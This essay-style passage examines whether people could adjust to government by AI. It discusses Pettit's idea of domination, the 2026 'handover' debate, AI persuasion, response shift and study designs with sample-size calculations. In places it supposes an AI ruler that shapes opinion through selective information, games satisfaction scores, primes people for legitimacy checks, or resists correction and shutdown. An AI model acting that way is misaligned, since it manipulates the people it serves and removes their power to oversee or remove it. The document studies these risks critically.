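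Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) is about preferences that people form in bad conditions, that are bad for their basic flourishing, and that they would probably give up in better conditions. She thinks outsiders are right to worry about these preferences but shouldn't assume that the people who have them can't think for themselves. A woman who eats last and gets the least food may know that she is hungry and have decided not to risk angering the husband who supports her. Khader wants outsiders to find out what trade-offs people face and work out any changes with them.

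Someone who praised an AI government might similarly be protecting their income, or they might mean it. If they meant it, a critic would need good grounds for telling them they were wrong. Mannoni claimed to know what the Malagasy unconsciously wanted, and a critic who dismissed a whole population's contentment as false would be making a similar claim.

### The kindly master

The test of whether people can still contest or reverse AI rule rests on Philip Pettit's idea of freedom, which doesn't depend on what people want. In *Republicanism* (1997), he considers a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave can do as he likes and may be happy, but he is unfree because the master could interfere at will. Pettit calls such power domination and defines freedom as its absence. Many other philosophers define freedom as the absence of interference, so they would consider the slave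 free to the extent that his master leaves him alone.

Isaiah Berlin argued that a prisoner can't free himself by ceasing to want to leave his cell. Pettit added that the prisoner can't free himself by charming the guard into unlocking the door either, because the guard could lock it again. On this view, adapting to AI rule can't make people freer, even if it makes them happier.

On Pettit's view, as Rost explains it, a state can coerce its citizens without dominating them if they have an equal share in controlling it. An AI would be harder to control than a state. A legal power to dismiss it wouldn't be enough, since Rost argues that people must also have the abilities needed to use that power. Somebody would also have to be able to take over the AI's work immediately, such as running the benefits office. And the AI would have to be corrigible, meaning that it cooperated when people corrected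 it or shut it down. Researchers don't yet know whether anyone can guarantee this in a system capable of resisting. Rost concludes that no institutional design now available would prevent domination by a permanently and vastly more capable AI, and that the problem needs new political theory.

By Pettit's standard, people who could no longer remove such an AI would not be free, even if they had all voted for it. John Stuart Mill similarly argued that people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery.

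One reply is that a master's mood may change, whereas an AI might be built so that it could never turn cruel. People would have a real check if they controlled something that would stop the AI from turning cruel, but if they had only its goodness to rely on, they would be in the slave's position. The case is less clear for an AI whose values nobody could change, including the AI itself. It would be rather like a constitution that can't be amended, and Pettit's theory doesn't fit it well because the theory is about agents who might change their minds.

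Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject Pettit's standard. They argue that how free people are depends on how likely others are to interfere with them. If they are right, a reliably kind AI could leave people freer than an erratic human government does.

### The handover dispute

These arguments became more practical in October 2026, when the blogger Scott Alexander published the essay "Against Against Handover". He argued that the state provides services, and that services may be automated. Teslo reports that he described several versions of handover and seemed to favour the fifth, which he called "God". In that version, people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned (meaning it wants what is good for them), and ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

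According to Mills, others in the industry make a similar case by comparing AI with self-driving cars. They argue that it makes sense for people to drive much less once the cars are demonstrably safer, and that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can prevent disasters better than anyone. This is a serious argument, because worse decisions kill people who don't consent to that either. But a passenger still tells the car where to go, so the comparison supports letting AI carry out decisions much more than letting it choose the goals. Governments also do things that are hard to describe as services, such as deciding what counts as a disability. Someone on Alexander's side could answer that a fully aligned AI would let people decide whatever they really wanted to decide for themselves.

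Teslo objects that it is unclear what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. She also doubts that anyone could show that an AI was benevolent. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) writes, "I do not consent." He argues that every person and every group is a coalition of conflicting wills, so there is no single set of human wishes for an AI to carry out. Any permanent settlement would have permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. People who lost out under human governments, some of them for centuries, could at least hope that the government would fall.

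Zhou's claim that perfect alignment is impossible is about how minds work, and it might be false. If it is, that would not undermine his other main claim, that the only future worth building is one in which people can perfect themselves, rather than one that supposedly solves all their problems for them.

Some people in the industry expect a handover without wanting one. Teslo quotes an employee of a large AI company who said that rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome" but that he could see no other option. He was resigned to it but, unlike the fox in the fable of the sour grapes, still admitted that he would have liked something else.

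In his post rejecting handover, Amodei also defended his record. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) quotes him as writing that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that his essays had constantly called for "legitimate democratic processes" to govern AI. Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* adds that he called government by AI a "terrible idea" and said the case against autocracy applied equally to it. He also refused to trade self-determination for efficiency, so his stated position on values is close to Teslo's.

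Not everyone believes him. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks. Mills had reported several of these, including Amodei's 2024 essay describing one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward. Mills also quoted him as saying there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if humans made worse decisions. Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The blogger Connor Williams, in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), thinks support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and says other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit.

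Lovely objects to what the companies are doing, whatever their executives believe. He writes that nobody voted for machines to replace people, so a truly democratic approach is incompatible with what Amodei is trying to do. Amodei made a related charge against his rivals, saying that they repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Automating people's labour could also lead to gradual disempowerment even if every company opposed handover.

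### When the ruler shapes opinion

According to system justification theory, people persuade themselves that their society is fair, much as the fox persuaded himself that he didn't want the grapes. An AI government could do the persuading for them. It might supply the school lessons, the news summaries and the assistant that people consult before they vote. It wouldn't have to lie, since it could choose which true stories people heard. This could happen without anyone intending it. A system trained to raise satisfaction scores might lower claimants' expectations if that were easier than shortening the queue.

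AI can already change political opinions. In experiments that Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2025, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with language models. Training the models to persuade made them up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to reduce accuracy. These were short conversations with people new to the system, whereas an AI government would have decades to persuade its citizens and detailed information about each one.

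The philosopher Bernard Williams argued, in essays published in 2005, that people's acceptance of a power doesn't justify it if the power itself produced that acceptance. He suggested asking whether people would still accept the power if they understood how they had come to accept it. For an AI government, this would mean showing people what it had told them, what it had left out and which messages it had tested on them, then asking whether they still accepted its rule. If their support collapsed, their earlier acceptance would have done little to justify that rule.

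The test can't require that nobody influenced them. Democratic states teach children to value democracy, and some persuasion leaves people better informed. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and colleagues, talking to a chatbot that offered counter-evidence reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and the change lasted at least two months. People could check that evidence elsewhere, but they couldn't if the AI controlled every source. An explanation of how the AI had influenced them would also be useless if the AI had written it to win them over. People outside the AI's control would have to keep the records.

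Another check is whether contentment changes when conditions do. If payments for back injuries fell by a third and approval among claimants did not change, something other than their treatment would be sustaining that approval. A third check, suggested by Elster's safeguard, is to give people a workable way out and see whether they take it. A sufficiently capable AI might prepare people for all of these checks, so the checks would be most reliable if people set them up before the AI had much influence.

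### Where evidence runs out

Much of the dispute over handing control to AI is about facts. Evidence could show whether anyone can verify that an AI is aligned, whether a legal power to dismiss it works in practice, and whether people's support lasts once they learn how the AI influenced them.

Suppose all this evidence favoured handing power to AI, except that nobody could ever take it back. The former councillor knows exactly how the AI has influenced her, has thought it over, and would still choose the choir. Bruckner's argument suggests that her contentment is as good as anyone's. Nussbaum would say that she lacks something every person should have, and Pettit would say that she is unfree. All three could agree on every fact about her life and still disagree about whether her contentment is enough. A poll could count how many people shared each view, but a majority who preferred comfort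 wouldn't prove the minority wrong, and they would also be deciding for their grandchildren.

People who keep the power to dismiss an AI can decide later that contentment is enough, but they can't reverse the choice once they give that power up. This is a good reason to keep it while the question of values is unsettled, though not a conclusive one, because if the AI did make better decisions, some people would die as a result of humans overruling it.

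## What research would show whether populations could adjust?

Nobody has followed a population from before AI gained authority over it until years afterwards. Yasseri and colleagues note that researchers know little about how trust in AI changes over long periods, and call for more natural experiments and long-running field studies. Such research could show whether people become content, which of them don't, and whether the population could still take back control, but it couldn't settle whether contentment is enough.

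### Measuring the five tests

Each of the five tests of adjustment would need its own measures.

| Test | Measures | How they can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Life satisfaction; mood sampled through the day | People may change how they use the scale |
| Everyday functioning | Health records; diaries of how people spend their time | The AI may change who sees a doctor |
| Legitimacy | Whether people think the AI is entitled to decide; whether they comply when nobody checks | People may comply out of habit |
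| Social peace | Protests, sabotage, mass refusals | Force can also keep people quiet |
| Ability to contest or reverse | Participation; appeals; perceived control; performance with the AI switched off | A right can exist in law after nobody is able to use it |

To sample mood, researchers would message people on their phones at random moments, perhaps six times a day for one week each year, and ask what they were doing and how they felt. A yearly question about life satisfaction can't replace this, because mood and life satisfaction can diverge, as they did among long-term unemployed Germans.

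Health records, such as antidepressant prescriptions and hospital admissions, don't depend on how people use a rating scale. But if the AI also ran the health service and approved fewer prescriptions, depression would seem to have fallen. Deaths are harder to miscount, though in a rich country so few people of working age die each year that only a very large study could detect a change.

Researchers can survey people about how much control they think they have, but need another test to find out whether they are right. Based on Maier and Seligman's definition of control, researchers could, with the agency's permission, submit pairs of invented appeals that differ only in whether they include new medical evidence. If the evidence never changes the result, claimants have no control over it, even if they say in surveys that they do.

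People may stop appealing because they trust an office or because they have given up on it. To help tell which, an independent panel could review a random sample of refused claims, and researchers could count how many of the people wrongly refused had appealed and how many had won. Turnout in council elections could also hold steady long after the council had stopped deciding anything, so it would help to count the decisions that residents had managed to change.

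For the last measure, staff would decide a sample of real cases without the AI once a year. The AI would decide the same cases separately, so that the exercise didn't delay anyone's rent. Researchers would compare the staff's speed and errors with the previous year's. Staff should get no warning, because a few weeks of practice could hide a decline in skill that had built up over years.

### When people use the scale differently

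Suppose a woman rates her life 7 out of 10 before an AI takes over her country's government, and 7 again ten years later. She may feel as good as before, or she may feel worse but expect less, so that she now gives a 7 to a life she would once have called a 6.

Health researchers call this kind of change "response shift". Sawatzky, Verdam and colleagues (2024), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, describe three forms. In recalibration, people change their standard for a given score. In reprioritization, they change how much each part of life matters to them. In reconceptualization, they change what they mean by a good life. Only recalibration is plainly a measurement error. If the woman now cares less about politics and more about singing, her second 7 may be accurate, and the change in her priorities may be how she adapted.

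A simple equation expresses the problem:

Rₜ = fₜ(Sₜ)

If the life satisfaction people report returns to its old level after a loss, either their actual satisfaction has recovered or they now use the scale differently. Prati and Senik write in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (2026) that no study has definitively separated these explanations. In their example, Ukrainians reported the same average life satisfaction in 2023, during Russia's full-scale invasion, as in 2018, which would mean they had adapted completely to war if they had used the scale the same way in both years. Prati and Senik's index, which uses people's memories of their past satisfaction to correct for changes in the scale, shows a significant fall.

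Response shift can be large enough to hide the harms that a study of AI rule would look for. Across 96 health studies, Sawatzky and colleagues found an average shift of 0.30 standard deviations. That average ignores direction, so shifts that raised or lowered scores both add to it, and chance alone would keep it above zero.

One common way to detect recalibration is the then-test, in which people rate their earlier life again by today's standards. The woman who answered 7 both times might now rate her old life an 8. Compared with that 8, her present 7 is a loss of one point, which her original answers did not show. The method relies on memory, which is a serious weakness here, since many Stockholm residents forgot that they had once opposed the congestion charge.

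*Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) compares eleven methods for detecting response shift and concludes that none is best. In one method, participants repeatedly rate the lives of imaginary people described in short vignettes. Researchers could describe a man whose benefit claim an AI has refused and who has no human to appeal to. If people rated his life 3 in the first year and 6 in the tenth, their standards or values would have changed, since the description stayed the same. Another method, structural equation modelling, tests whether the relationships between answers to different questions have changed. If satisfaction with politics once rose and fell with overall satisfaction but no longer does, people have probably stopped counting politics as part of a good life.

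Researchers could also compare people's scores with their behaviour. *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time* proposes that if people have become stricter about giving high scores, the link between low scores and what unhappy people do should weaken. Under AI rule, the worry is that people would instead become more lenient. If people who reported a 7 after ten years were moving away and drinking as much as people who reported a 5 at the start, a 7 would probably mean less than it used to. Researchers would need several of these checks, and they would have to ask the first questions before the AI took over.

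### Panels that start early

The cheapest of four useful designs is a panel survey that begins before AI systems gain more authority. Germany and Britain already run large panels, so researchers would only need to add questions about perceived control and legitimacy. They would need several years of answers from before the change, because satisfaction can start to fall long before people lose status, as it did before people became unemployed. Researchers could then apply the event-study regression that economists use for unemployment to see whether any drop in satisfaction faded, and after how long.

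A panel study can follow people for decades through decisions that matter to them, but it can't easily isolate a cause. If AI took over a country's courts and benefits offices in the same years as it took a third of the jobs, the data would show only the combined effect. Researchers could reduce this problem by recording, for each person, which decisions an AI had made and whether a human could have overruled it. These records would matter even more under gradual disempowerment, which has no starting date.

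### Towns that change over at different times

A government that planned to introduce AI decisions everywhere could do so in random order. For example, 60 benefits offices could switch in six randomly chosen batches of ten, one batch every six months. Researchers could use the offices that had not yet switched to estimate what would have happened without the AI.

Britain did something similar, though not in a random order, when it introduced a benefit called Universal Credit area by area from 2013. Sophie Wickham and colleagues reported in 2020 that after the benefit reached an area, psychological distress among unemployed people rose by about 6.6 percentage points relative to people who were not unemployed. This design can therefore detect effects on claimants' mental health when a state changes how it treats them.

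Changing the towns over in random order would make the result more convincing, but the comparison would end when the last batch changed over, after two and a half years, so the study couldn't show whether a loss had faded by the fifth year. People in the waiting towns might also start worrying before their own changeover. The study would also cover only one service, whereas people under full AI rule would have no other authority to turn to.

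The usual analysis can also mislead. In 2021 the economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that a standard regression partly uses places that changed early as the comparison for places that changed later. That comparison gives a misleading answer if people in the early towns are still adapting, which is what the study is trying to measure. Researchers should compare each town only with towns that have not yet changed.

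### Clubs with an AI committee

Governments seldom let researchers decide who has authority, but allotment societies, housing cooperatives and online communities might. These groups make decisions their members care about, such as who gets a plot and whom to suspend. Researchers could randomly assign each group to one of four arrangements for a year or more.

| | Members can take control back | Members cannot take control back |
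|---|---|---|
| Human decision-makers | A committee that a majority can dismiss | A committee that stays all year |
| AI decision-maker | An AI that a majority can dismiss | An AI that stays all year |

Both sets of AI groups would use the same system, with the same powers and appeals procedure, and would differ only in whether members could take back control. If members fared worse under the AI they couldn't dismiss, losing the power to dismiss it would be harmful in itself, however good its decisions. Comparing the AI groups with the two kinds of human committee would show whether people object to being ruled by a machine or to being stuck with any ruler. Surveys about AI in government have not separated these objections.

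Some groups would use their power to dismiss the AI. Researchers should still count them in the arm they started in, because part of the benefit of being able to dismiss a bad ruler comes from doing it. At the end of the year, every group would run its own affairs for a month, which would show whether members of the AI groups had forgotten how.

Members' reactions might depend on what the AI decides or on knowing that an AI decided it. Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment by Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues that separated these effects. People played a repeated cooperation game with either a human or a program, and the researchers told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. The programs were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when people learned that they were playing with a program. Researchers can justify such deception in a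 short game, but it would be much harder to justify misleading people for a year about who was making their decisions.

### Several hundred losses of authority

Only history can show what happens over several generations. Researchers could choose a period and list every known case in which a population lost authority over its own affairs, including annexations, forced mergers of towns, and bankrupt cities put under a state-appointed manager. They would need a full list because the best-known cases are mostly disasters. Coders who did not know what happened next would rate the violence, material loss and cultural suppression in each case, how foreign the new ruler was, and how much hope people had of regaining authority. A second team would record the deaths, suicides, emigration and revolts that followed.

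Peaceful losses of authority would be especially valuable to study, because they can happen without the violence and poverty that make colonial cases so hard to interpret. In 2007, for example, Denmark merged most of its municipalities, cutting the number from 271 to 98. People in the merged municipalities lost only a little authority, and David Dreyer Lassen and Søren Serritzlew reported in 2011 that these residents became less confident of their ability to understand and take part in local politics.

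Even several hundred cases couldn't fully separate the effects of losing authority from those of whatever made a population easy to take over. Rulers also wrote many of the surviving records. The dataset could be used to test whether losing self-rule does lasting harm to people who keep their wealth and safety, but because all the rulers were human, it couldn't be used to test whether people would feel differently about being ruled by an AI.

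### How many people would it take?

The club experiment would have to be large. Suppose researchers want to detect a harm of 0.2 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 10, life-satisfaction answers typically have a standard deviation of about two points, so this would be a drop of about 0.4, roughly half of what German men reported in their first year of unemployment. If researchers could assign people individually, the number they would need in each arm is

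n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 393

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the harm if it exists.

But the researchers would assign whole clubs, and members of a club tend to resemble one another. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance as the share of all variation that lies between groups. If it is 0.05 and each club has 50 members, researchers must multiply the sample by

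1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.45

That makes about 1,356 people, or 28 clubs of 50, in each arm. Doubling the club size to 100 would only reduce this to 24 clubs per arm. A lower correlation would help much more, since at 0.01 only 12 clubs of 50 would be enough. Nobody knows the true correlation for clubs under an AI, so a small pilot study to estimate it would be worth its cost.

These numbers are for finding harm. To show that people have adjusted, researchers need an equivalence test, which asks whether any difference is too small to matter. They must first choose a margin, here 0.1 standard deviations in either direction. They can then claim equivalence only if the data rule out both a harm larger than 0.1 and a benefit larger than 0.1. If the true difference is exactly zero, each arm needs

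n = 2(1.645 + 1.28)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,713

| Aim | People per arm, assigned individually | Clubs of 50 per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a harm of 0.2 | 393 | 28 |
| Show equivalence within 0.1, if the true difference is 0 | 1,713 | 119 |
| Show equivalence within 0.1, if the true harm is 0.05 | 4,947 | 342 |

Halving the difference of interest quadruples the sample, which accounts for most of the increase. The last row shows that the task quickly becomes impractical if AI rule does even a little harm. A study of all four arrangements would need 476 clubs and nearly 24,000 people even under the second row's assumptions.

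### Why adjustment is harder to prove than harm

A study that finds no significant harm has not shown that people adjusted, because it may have been too small to detect it. If participants ignore the AI's decisions or answer questions at random, the groups being compared will look more alike. This tends to hide harm, and in a large enough study it can make equivalence easier to show.

Researchers could reject the claim that a population has adjusted if they found one clear harm, but to support the claim they would need good results on all five tests. If a population really had adjusted, and the study had an 80 per cent chance of confirming each result, it would confirm all five only about a third of the time, assuming the results were independent. An average can also hide harm to a minority. If one member in ten lost a point of life satisfaction and the rest each gained a ninth of a point,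 the average would not change. The study would need enough people to examine separately those likely to do worst, such as former committee members and people who depended on the club for their housing.

### Low stakes and short memories

Even a very large club experiment would give governments only limited evidence. Losing a garden plot is much less serious than losing a disability benefit, which may mean losing a home. Volunteers would probably be more comfortable with AI than people who refused to take part. The volunteers could also leave, and they would still live in a country run by humans.

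A year might also be the wrong length. The study could measure people's early enthusiasm, before the AI had made enough mistakes for them to notice, or their resentment at its worst. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists as an unsolved problem how to connect short experiments to long-term change in mixed populations of humans and AI.

No experiment of this kind could include children who had never known life without AI rule. A then-test would be meaningless to them because they would have no earlier life to compare with. If towns came under AI rule at different times, researchers could later compare people who were two years old at the change with people who were twelve. But if the younger group were content, researchers couldn't tell from their answers whether AI rule suited them or they had never learned what else to want.

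The AI could influence the answers too. Participants who use it every day may have adopted its view of how well it governs, and they couldn't report this if they hadn't noticed it. People outside the AI's control should write the questions and conduct at least some interviews face to face. In online surveys, AI programs can also pose as respondents. Panels that recruit people at random are much harder to fill with fake reports of contentment. Pew Research Center calculates that someone with five such programs could earn $30,000 a month from surveys that anyone can join, but about $22 from its own panel, where each person has one account and receives few surveys.

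### Could simulated people answer instead?

Studies of real people would take years, so some researchers may be tempted to ask a language model how people would respond. They would give the model a person's background, and perhaps some of the person's earlier answers, and have it reply as that person.

The fairest test of this method uses questions nobody has answered yet, so the model can't have memorised the results. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the profiles of 1,271 Baltimore-area residents, with their answers to 258 questions. They registered its predictions for 22 new questions before 1,161 residents answered them in 2026. The model ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, compared with about 0.2 for two simple statistical forecasts. It also predicted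 very well which questions would divide city residents from those in the surrounding county.

The model predicted much less reliably how widely people's answers would vary (0.31), and simulated residents resembled one another more than real ones did. It failed to predict which questions would divide conservatives from liberals (0.08), partly because the two groups hardly differed in their answers. Some individual predictions were badly wrong. For example, the model predicted that 64 per cent of residents would have opened their windows in the past day, but only 37.5 per cent had.

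Those questions were about ordinary matters such as shops and walking. Simulations seem to do worse on unfamiliar subjects. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that simulated answers came within about two percentage points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or lower-profile questions. Their employer, Verasight, sells surveys of real people, so it has a reason to publicise failures. Pew also depends on human respondents, but it is a non-profit, and it reached a similar conclusion. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated surveys estimate the public mood poorly, with especially large errors about Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that they exaggerate differences between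 groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

Models also simulate particular people poorly. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people with their simulated doubles in 19 preregistered studies and found an average correlation of only about 0.2.

Simulated experiments often get the direction of an effect right. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) found this for several effects, but their size, and who was most affected, varied from model to model. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant in humans. Simulations that so often produce significant effects where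 human studies did not can hardly establish that AI rule would do no harm.

*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) reports the errors most relevant to AI rule. It tested how well four models could predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models' average error was between 1.57 and 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression. All four gave too little weight to perceived freedom and made their largest errors about the least satisfied people. The models would therefore probably underestimate the harm of losing control and be worst at identifying the people who suffer most. These models were small or are now old, so today's may be more accurate.

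The main difficulty is that nobody has lived under AI rule, so even better models could draw only on what people have written about it, much of it science fiction. Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed how this can go wrong by giving four models invented research that linked life satisfaction to unicorn voices and dinosaur companions. Three of the models extended the invented link to situations whose descriptions merely used similar words.

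Simulated respondents could still help researchers choose between draft questions. Hullman and colleagues recommend using simulated respondents for exploration, and for adding precision to a study that has enough human answers to measure and correct the model's errors. In a study of how people adjust to AI rule, those human answers would have to come from people who had lived under it.

### Consent, stopping and misuse

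Members of a club can agree to an experiment, but people cannot easily avoid one when their benefits office switches to AI decisions. At the least, an elected body should approve the study in public, and anyone should be able to have a human decide their case instead. The people who objected most would use that right. To keep the comparison fair, researchers could still include them in the results for the office where they applied.

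Consent is hardest for the arrangement in which members can't dismiss the AI. An ethical study would need an outside committee with the power to end it, because participants who later regretted agreeing would otherwise have no way out. Researchers therefore can't ethically test permanent AI rule.

The researchers should write the stopping rules before the study begins, and the committee should review measures such as hospital admissions and evictions every few months. Repeated checks make false alarms more likely, and five checks, each with a 5 per cent risk, give about a 14 per cent chance of at least one. Researchers running medical trials usually require stronger evidence at early checks for this reason. In a club experiment the committee could accept more false alarms, because stopping unnecessarily would do little harm compared with missing a rise in suicides.

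Ending the study could also do harm. In Schulz's study, nursing-home residents appeared to decline after they lost control over their visits. Clubs that had grown used to an AI would need help running themselves again, and clubs that had gained a say should keep it.

Researchers who use AI to interview people or analyse what they say also face questions about what to disclose. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (2026), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, offers a framework for reporting such uses and discusses how to protect participants. But the greatest danger may come from accurate, properly disclosed findings. If studies showed that people complained less when an AI offered them small choices and told them that its rule was permanent, a government could use the results to keep people quiet without giving them any more power.

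Keeping such findings secret would not protect people much, because a company that serves millions of people can run the same experiments privately. Researchers would be safer publishing what happened to people's actual control alongside every gain in contentment, and refusing funding from anyone who wanted only the contentment figures. If a kinder refusal letter halved the number of appeals from people with damaged backs, it would look like a success in a study that measured only satisfaction. But if the independent panel found that the AI was wrongly refusing as many claims as before, that would show the letter had persuaded people to give up money they were owed.
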